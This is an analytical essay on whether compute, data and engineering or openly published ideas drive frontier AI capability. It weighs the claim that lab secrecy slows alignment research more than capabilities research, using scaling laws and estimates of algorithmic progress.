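# Compute, Engineering and Published Ideas as Drivers of Frontier AI Capability

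## The dispute and the terms it needs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models improve because the companies use more computing power ("compute") and better training data, their engineers get better at the work, and researchers come up with new algorithmic ideas, some of which they publish openly. Nearly everyone agrees that all of these contribute, but they disagree about how much each one does.

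The answer matters for a dispute about secrecy. AI companies used to publish much of their research and now publish less. That affects capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful, and also alignment research, the work of making models do what people intend and of finding out when they don't. One side of the dispute holds that alignment research suffers more. In premises, the argument runs:

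1. Frontier capability comes mostly from compute, data and in-house engineering, and secrecy leaves all of these intact.
2. Alignment research lives mostly on ideas, which outsiders must be able to test and build on.
3. So secrecy slows alignment research proportionally more than it slows capabilities research.

We can call this conclusion the secrecy asymmetry. It concerns the proportional slowdown in each field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secrecy slowed capabilities research by 5 percent and alignment research by 30 percent. The asymmetry would hold even if capabilities research, the larger field, had lost more papers. Whether secrecy was worthwhile would still be open, because someone who thinks alignment mainly needs time might accept that slowdown in alignment research in return for slower capabilities research.

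*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related case against alignment researchers withholding their own work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, announced in 2018 that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". The essay argues that withholding work isolates alignment researchers and slows AI only slightly. That judgement depends on the size of the slowdown, which the essay does not estimate.

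The rationale for Premise 2 is that if companies keep safety research internal, each company needs its own copy of every research team, and outside researchers have to guess which problems have already been solved, as *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) points out. A commenter on *Seth Herd's Shortform* estimates that capabilities researchers and engineers outnumber their alignment counterparts by more than ten to one, and infers that an idea one alignment researcher holds back will soon occur to someone working on capabilities. If the ratio is right, it also means that fewer people could rediscover an alignment result that a company withholds.

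The counter-argument is that capabilities research also grew out of open science. The standard example is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers described in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (2024) credits the wide circulation of that paper with speeding up the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT. According to *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a state that turns to secret technological development gains at first, then loses those gains to poor scientific exchange and growing corruption. He also allowed that secrecy works well as a short-term weapon, because a society that closes suddenly keeps its open habits for a while. If the same is true of companies, a laboratory could stop publishing and see no harm for years.

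The two sides disagree about premise 1, and it is the premise to test. If it is false, the asymmetry loses its main support, however much alignment research depends on openness. The premise also contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. Compute, data and engineering might produce most of the capability, but secrecy might still damage the engineering, because engineers read other people's papers.

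### How a developer makes a frontier model

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki thinks the many other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

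Post-training is everything after that. It turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's training program reinforces the behaviour that scores well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says Anthropic's models learn at this stage to solve science problems, to write code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Capability training and alignment training therefore happen in the same stage, so a company that hides its post-training methods hides some of its methods for both. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders name post-training methods as the most important knowledge that insiders have and outsiders lack. They note that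 very little is public about how frontier companies train a model's character, or how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capabilities.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and the training program needs about four more to work out the adjustment. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla from 2022, comes to

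6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, adds that these include models that advanced the frontier. The 10^26 ceiling is about 170 times the Chinchilla figure. Training compute excludes research compute, which a company uses for experiments before and around the final run.

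Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text held out of its training data, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is why the loss is also called log-perplexity. In this example the perplexity is 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

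Companies long treated these numbers as confidential. In November 2026 OpenAI published them for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent.

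Loss covers only pretraining, so it can miss large gains in capability from later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Comparing losses between companies is also unreliable, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way and tests on its own data.

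### Software progress, ideas and know-how

A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the second route software progress, meaning any improvement in algorithms or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. One example is the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer. Another is better filtering of training data.

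The compute-efficiency gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given capability. If a model needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP before a change and needs 10^25 after it, the gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain, so a developer who makes that change and still uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the old technique. Most estimates have the gain growing severalfold a year, with very wide error bars. The definition assumes that an improvement gives the same gain at every scale, which is often false. It also works less well when a small model learns from the outputs of a large one (distillation), because the small model's apparent efficiency depends on the compute used to train the large one.

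Software progress includes improvements that never appear in papers, such as a cleaner dataset that a company paid for and never described to anyone. The secrecy dispute therefore requires dividing improvements by who can use them. A published idea is a technique described openly in enough detail for others to use it. Examples include the transformer and two methods from the Chinese company DeepSeek, MLA (a more efficient version of a part of the transformer) and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm). In-house know-how is the techniques, data and engineering skill that a developer keeps to itself. *Are AGI labs building up important intangibles* adds organisational practices, internal tools and relationships with key outside organisations, which a new entrant would struggle to buy. Even developers who release their models for anyone to download tend to keep the mix of training data private,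 as Buck and Anders point out.

The boundary moves when private knowledge is published. According to the same post, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, the rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. The laws then became a published idea, but those two companies learned little they could use from the publication.

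Some secrets, such as OpenAI's loss figures, fall outside this division because they don't reveal how to train a model. Pachocki conceded that publishing these figures shows competitors where the company stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. A company could also tell the public what its models can and cannot do without disclosing its training methods. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that sharing this information reduces risk significantly, even if it draws more investment into the field.

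### Level, growth and difference

People who ask what drives AI capability may be asking about level, growth or difference. The level question is what it takes to build a model as capable as today's best. The growth question is what changed between an earlier date and a later one. The difference question is why one developer's model is better than another's at a single date. Writers often fail to distinguish these questions, and a correct answer to one can be badly wrong for another.

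For example, suppose one company has 10^26 FLOP of training compute, another has 10^25, and the transformer gives each a compute-efficiency gain of 50. Their effective compute is then 5 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^26. Without the transformer, both figures would fall by a factor of 50, but the first company would still have ten times as much as the second. The transformer therefore explains much of the level of effective compute but none of the difference between the companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* states the general rule that a technique helping every developer by the same factor leaves the one with less compute as far behind as before. Real frontier laboratories are in this position because they all build on the transformer.

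The transformer's contribution to growth depends on the period measured. It contributed heavily while developers were switching to it. Once they had all switched, it could add to growth only if its advantage over older designs widens as compute increases, which small-scale experiments suggest it does.

OpenAI's record separates level from growth in another way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. He concluded that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. Pachocki's view that intelligence comes mostly from pretraining can still be right. His claim concerns the level, and Mowshowitz's concerns growth over one period. From GPT-5.3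 onwards pretraining improved again, so the answer for growth has since changed. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small.)

Supporters of premise 1 can cite a figure that needs the same care. Researchers at MIT analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, according to MIT FutureTech's summary, *3 Questions* (2026). This finding concerns why some models in the sample outperform others. Nearly all language models from those years are transformers, so comparing them cannot show how much the transformer contributes to performance. Published ideas could still account for a great deal of the overall level of performance.

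If every company stopped publishing tomorrow, they would all still have the ideas that are already public, such as the transformer. The counter-argument from open science is therefore strongest when applied to the level of capability, where it shows what openness contributed in the past. How much secrecy would slow capabilities research from now on depends on growth, and specifically on how much of the next few years' improvement would have reached developers through papers. The difference between companies affects which of them would lose most. A company that leads because it has the most compute would lose little if everyone stopped publishing, while a company with a tenth of the compute would lose access to the leader's ideas without gaining any compute.

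## The case that compute does most of the work

Supporters of premise 1 often start from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The essay is older than today's large language models, and people have since used it to justify scaling them up.

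### The bitter lesson

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, most researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but the system that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, but that work proved irrelevant or harmful once others applied search at scale. Self-play also mattered in Go, where a program learned to estimate the strength of a position by playing against itself.

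In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract into their systems. They lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. In computer vision, early programs searched for edges and simple shapes that researchers had specified. Neural networks that learn from images later replaced these programs.

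Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if compute were fixed, which would make human knowledge almost the only way to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better than those that can't. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but working on one leaves less time for the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using extra compute.

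The lesson is therefore to prefer ideas that keep improving as compute grows, above all search and learning. People often read it more crudely. A 2026 article on the economics site Econlib, for example, explains scaling in AI as larger models trained on more data with more compute, which could easily lead a reader to think that ideas don't matter. But Sutton's own cases relied on ideas such as self-play and convolution (a network design that applies the same small filter all over an image). The phoneme rules of the 1970s would achieve very little even on modern chips.

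This suggests an objection to premise 1, that somebody had to find the methods that scale. Neil Thompson, who studies the effects of computing power at MIT, looked at fields such as weather prediction, where the compute behind the models has grown a trillionfold. He explains in MIT's *Q&A* that people had to keep reworking their algorithms to exploit a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power.

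A method that scales can stay useful for decades. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton described AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a much earlier backgammon program, plus an innovation in how it searched. On that account, most of the method behind AlphaGo was already known, but using it required more compute. This is less reassuring about the future, because nobody knows in advance which new idea will scale. A developer could lose a great deal if a competitor hid an idea as important as the transformer, even though it loses little when a competitor hides a small refinement.

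Sutton's explanation also fits the present boom less well than it fits the history. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on future compute, puts the growth of frontier training systems at about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows only 1.39-fold a year. Over four years, cheaper computation accounts for a factor of about 4 and higher spending for a factor of about 43. Companies can't raise spending at that rate for long, so a forecast that extends the bitter lesson depends on continued investment as well as better chips.

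Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but that they also put in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects them to be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, by trying things and seeing what happens. Language models would then be another example, like hand-built chess programs, of a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

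Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton said nothing prevented this in principle, but such combinations had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. Patel's approach has worked well so far. Reinforcement learning on top of pretraining accounts for much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. But Sutton wants a system that keeps learning throughout its working life, and this approach hasn't produced one. He also called the lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

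### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton gave no figures for how much a given amount of compute improves performance. Scaling laws provide them, and the discovery that scaling is predictable was itself a published idea. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, reported that error falls as a power law as the training set grows, so every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion.

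The best-known formula for language models comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on finite data, and it shrinks as D grows. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β by training many models and fitting the formula to the results.

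The original estimates were slightly wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table below applies these values to a model of Chinchilla's size, then to models with 10 and 100 times the parameters and data.

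| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

Each step multiplies compute by a hundred, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. The first step lowers the loss by 0.088 (0.115 with the original constants, before rounding) and the second by 0.039. Each removes about 56 percent of the loss above E, so returns diminish at a known rate. Adding parameters alone gives limited gains. By the same formula, an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, worse than the loss in the second row.

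A fall of 0.088 is small, but Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the increases in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each about 70-fold, both brought very perceptible improvements. If parameters and data grew in step, a 70-fold increase in compute would remove a little over half of the loss above E. *The Scaling Paradox* treats needing this much compute as a sign of brute force, because in most activities needing 70 times the resources for a visible improvement would count as failure. That is a fair description of the curve, and it was true throughout the years when scaling was producing its most famous results.

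### Spending instead of waiting

Because the gains from scale are predictable, a company can train a series of small models, fit a scaling law to the results, calculate the loss of a much larger model and decide whether the improvement is worth the price. It cannot make the same calculation for an idea that no one has had yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, and many developers and investors use it to guide major decisions.

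Suppose a competitor has a secret technique that makes training three times as compute-efficient, and a company without it is planning a $100 million training run. The company can wait until the secret leaks or its own staff rediscover it, or it can spend roughly $300 million and get the same result now. If it spends the money, the secret hardly delays it, as premise 1 requires. But a company can't make up for many secrets this way, because their gains multiply. Matching five independent techniques of the same strength would take 243 times the compute, which is more than any company can buy.

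The forecasts have limits too. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested whether the Chinchilla formula, fitted to smaller runs, could predict the loss of larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A company can therefore predict the loss of a run three times larger than its last more reliably than that of a run a thousand times larger.

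Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss does not directly predict its usefulness or revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which improved as the scaling laws predicted and which OpenAI discontinued anyway.

### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker accepts that scaling has worked. She calls size "the most de-risked tool we have" and notes that a proposal to train a bigger model fits quarterly planning better than a proposal to look for a new technique. But she argues that the link between compute and performance is weakening. Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with about 4.5 percent of the parameters.

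She also tracked models of up to 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Over two years, the average score of each day's best small model rose from about 39 to 77 percent.

Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data and to techniques that add little or no training compute, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, having it reason step by step, or training it on the outputs of a stronger model. In her view, architecture and optimisation determine how much each unit of compute improves a model, and this matters most for the pace of progress.

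A model with fewer parameters can still take more compute to train. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio suggests because small models are cheaper to run. Meta reported training Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla used. The largest developers made the same choice. According to Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), frontier models had an order of magnitude fewer parameters than GPT-4 by December 2024.

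Extra data can't be the full explanation, however. Under the formula with the corrected constants, a model with 8 billion parameters can never get below a loss of 1.991, however much text it is trained on, and Chinchilla is already at 1.974. If an 8-billion-parameter model overtakes a well-trained model many times its size, either the constants must have changed or the benchmark rewards skills that the smaller model acquired after pretraining. Both possibilities support Hooker's argument. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the compatible point that scaling laws quantify the bitter lesson, but better architectures and training algorithms have steeper scaling laws.

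A second reply is that Hooker compares newer small models with older large ones. This shows that techniques improved between the two dates, but not that compute had stopped helping at either date. A developer who applies the newer techniques to a larger model should normally do better still, and a higher return on compute is a reason to buy more of it. Her evidence is strong that better techniques contributed a lot to the growth in capability, but much weaker that rich developers have lost their advantage over poor ones.

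Her list of techniques poses another problem for premise 1, because she cites openly available papers for each of them, so by 2024 they were published ideas. According to a summary of her 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, by the training company DAIR.AI, she argues that belief in scaling sidelined academics and led industry laboratories to stop publishing. If she is right, companies may have stopped partly because they underrated how much they gained from other people's papers.

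### Whether returns have levelled off

GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to the newsletter Transformer, which cited Epoch AI. That made it reasonable in 2025 to suspect that pretraining had reached its limits. Transformer also set out the case that the pause in pretraining growth was temporary, because data centres take time to build and developers had found that post-training was, for the moment, a more efficient way to turn compute into performance.

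The evidence from late 2026 favours that explanation. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before, and the curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic also slopes downwards. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) said OpenAI's figures confirmed what he had argued for a year, that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring next to reinforcement learning. He also wanted to see the loss plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI plotted it against dates, so the fall could come from more compute, better techniques, or both.

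It was probably both. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a mundane explanation for the sudden drop: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused compute almost at once. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks that gains in compute efficiency, rather than more compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Pretraining would then still be producing gains, but for a reason closer to Hooker's than to the popular version of Sutton's.

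The AI company Magic has published the kind of chart Raschka wanted, for its own models, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. It measures loss in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Four models trained with about 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP scored 0.552, 0.487, 0.431 and 0.406. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss, though the last one lowered it least. On the same chart, Magic's training recipe needs 16 to 29 times less compute than four open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2, to reach their scores. A 29-fold saving is equivalent to about one and a half tenfold increases in compute.

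## Splitting progress into compute and software

Magic's chart compares training recipes at a single date. Researchers add dates to the same kind of chart to find out how much of the growth in capability came from compute and how much from software.

### The standard method

The chart shows capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, which is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in compute takes up the same width. Models that share a recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data, fall roughly on a rising straight line. A software improvement moves the line to the left, because the new recipe reaches each score with less compute. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines gives the compute-efficiency gain. If that distance is one tenfold step, the gain is 10.

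Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and a year later trains another with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a recipe ten times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown 50-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and we can use those to divide the credit. Compute contributed 0.7 orders of magnitude and software contributed 1, so software's share is 1/1.7, or 59 percent.

Researchers can't observe the gain from software directly, so they estimate how much capability the extra compute should have added and attribute the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity. Economists estimate how much output the growth in capital and labour should have added, and count the remainder, called the Solow residual, as technological progress. Because the software estimate is also a remainder, it includes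 any error in the compute figures. The method also usually assumes that the benefit of better software is the same at every level of compute, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some ideas help more as compute grows.

There are two ways to estimate how fast the line moves. The simpler one is to fix a capability level, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fit a trend through those records. This requires few assumptions, but each trend usually rests on a handful of models, so one pair can distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

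The alternative is to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and release date across all models at once. This uses far more of the data, but the wrong equation can produce a badly wrong estimate.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Much of the later literature starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The paper measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text.

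Their equation is the Chinchilla formula with one change. It replaces the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × (Y − Y0))

Here Y is the publication date, Y0 is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the annual rates at which software increases the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so software increases effective compute at the rate g_N + g_D. The researchers tested about 90 versions of the equation, each on models they had left out of the fit.

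They concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8× a year. The final version of the paper gives a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, or from 64× down to 1.5× a year. The central estimate from the researchers' preferred equation fell from 8.4 months (2.7× a year) in the first version to 6.1 months (3.9× a year) in the final one. As a check, they tracked the least compute used to reach two fixed levels of performance and found slower progress, with halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months.

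Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 gives a software gain of about 22,000×. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 42 percent of the combined gain and compute for 58 percent. Ho and colleagues warned against relying on this calculation because they never observed a gain as large as 10,000× in their data. A small model with every modern technique might not match a model thousands of times its size.

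They also divided up the improvement in prediction itself using Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Scaling accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. The split depends heavily on the period. In one illustrative calculation, better use of data accounted for 43.8 percent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 5 percent between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 a year later, when developers were raising compute much faster.

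These results describe pretraining up to 2023. They leave out post-training, so they miss the techniques behind reasoning models.

### The Rosetta Stone estimate

Benchmarks of practical skills cover more of what post-training adds, but many stop being informative within a year or two because the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score follows

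score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not the number of training tokens), and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models tested on the benchmarks used for each. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

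The researchers then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with each unit of log compute, and b stands for the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Meta models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The models in each family share a recipe and differ in compute, so software quality stays roughly constant within a family. The average slope was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for each frontier model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of software progress with compute alone, a developer would have to raise log F by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. The annual gain is therefore

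exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate's main weakness is its dependence on k, which varies between model families. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives a software gain of 4× a year, compared with 5× for the original LLaMA family and 20× for LLaMA 3.1. Capability rises more slowly with compute in the LLaMA 3.1 family, so the equation attributes more of the overall progress to software. The researchers had no explanation for the difference.

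They also tried other methods on much the same data. Estimating k from all the models together gave 2.7× a year, and a regression on compute and date gave 20×. Tracking the least compute used to reach fixed levels of capability gave a median of 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×. They considered the 6× estimate more reliable, but the spread shows how much the result depends on the method.

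Some of the measured progress could also come from developers tuning models to well-known tests. The researchers found that capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which frontier companies report results than on those for which they don't. The difference was equivalent to less than three months of frontier progress and was not statistically significant.

### From 1.1× to 300× a year

In February 2026 Anson Ho, first author on both papers, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The central estimates for pretraining, or mostly pretraining, ranged from 3× to 16× a year, and their error bars spanned about 1.1× to 300×. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. He said the guess might change from one day to the next.

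Ho argues that progress is at least severalfold a year because different methods and individual comparisons both support that conclusion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho also derived a gain of 2× to 5× a year on MMLU from OpenAI's models without reasoning training.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, notes that three figures agree closely: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, and an estimate of about 3× a year from falling prices. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the price estimate is based on the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the price estimate as 3.22×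 a year, calculated from the cost of running models at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

At 10× a year, efficiency would have risen nearly a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho also found this hard to believe, because the two models have fairly similar designs. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and that a few ideas produced larger gains as compute grew.

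### What the estimates imply

To turn these rates into shares, we need the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 5× a year since 2020 for frontier language models, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. Software's share is then

log(software growth) / (log(software growth) + log(5)).

| Software progress per year | Where the figure comes from | Growth in effective compute per year | Software's share |
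|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Bottom of the published range | 5.5× | 6% |
| 2× | Bottom of Ho's 80% interval | 10× | 30% |
| 3× | 2024 estimate, rounded | 15× | 41% |
| 6× | Rosetta Stone estimate | 30× | 53% |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 50× | 59% |
| 50× | Top of Ho's 80% interval | 250× | 71% |
| 300× | Top of the published range | 1,500× | 78% |

Software contributes more than compute if it improves by more than 5× a year. Ho's interval includes rates above and below 5×, so it is unclear from the evidence which of the two contributes more. Uncertainty about compute growth affects the split much less. At Ho's best guess, software's share is 62 percent if compute grows 4× a year and 56 percent if it grows 6×.

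Other estimates use more cautious inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts compute growth at 5× a year but puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at 2× to 6×, which makes software's share 30 to 53 percent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies better hardware (1.5× a year), higher investment (2.5×) and better algorithms into a total of about 10× a year, which it calls conservative. This implies about 2.7× for algorithms, a software share of 43 percent. Its compute figure measures growth in the hardware stock rather than in individual training runs, so it is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

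### Why the split is fragile

Compute and software improved together, so a model from 2025 usually has more compute, better algorithms and better data than one from 2021. A line fitted through all the models is therefore too steep, because it attributes some of the gains from software to compute. This is why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated software progress at only 2.7× a year when it estimated k from every model together. Including the date in the regression attributes some of the gains to software, but because compute and software rise together, small changes in the data can greatly change the split. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that researchers may attribute to software gains that rising compute produced or made possible.

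Companies often make the problem worse by not disclosing how much compute they used, so researchers rely on outside estimates or leave the model out. Ho and colleagues gathered data on more than 400 models for the 2024 paper and could use only about 60 percent of them. The main Rosetta Stone estimate takes its slope from twelve models, all from one company. If outsiders underestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the growth rate would be unaffected, but an error that grew over time would distort it. For example, if developers use more and more compute for post-training and outsiders fail to count it, the missing compute will look like software progress.

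In the 2024 equation, software quality also depends only on the date, so every developer is equally efficient at a given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university, in the same year. Magic's lead over the open models on its chart suggests that the differences between developers can be large.

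Developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their algorithms work in smaller experiments, so their efficiency can be related to how much compute and data they use. Differences in efficiency would then bias the estimate of software progress, not just add noise. The companies with the best algorithms may also have the largest datasets, in which case the equation would attribute to data some gains that came from better algorithms, and would underestimate software progress. Alternatively, a company with better algorithms might stop at a modest dataset because it is already ahead, which would lead the equation to overestimate software progress.

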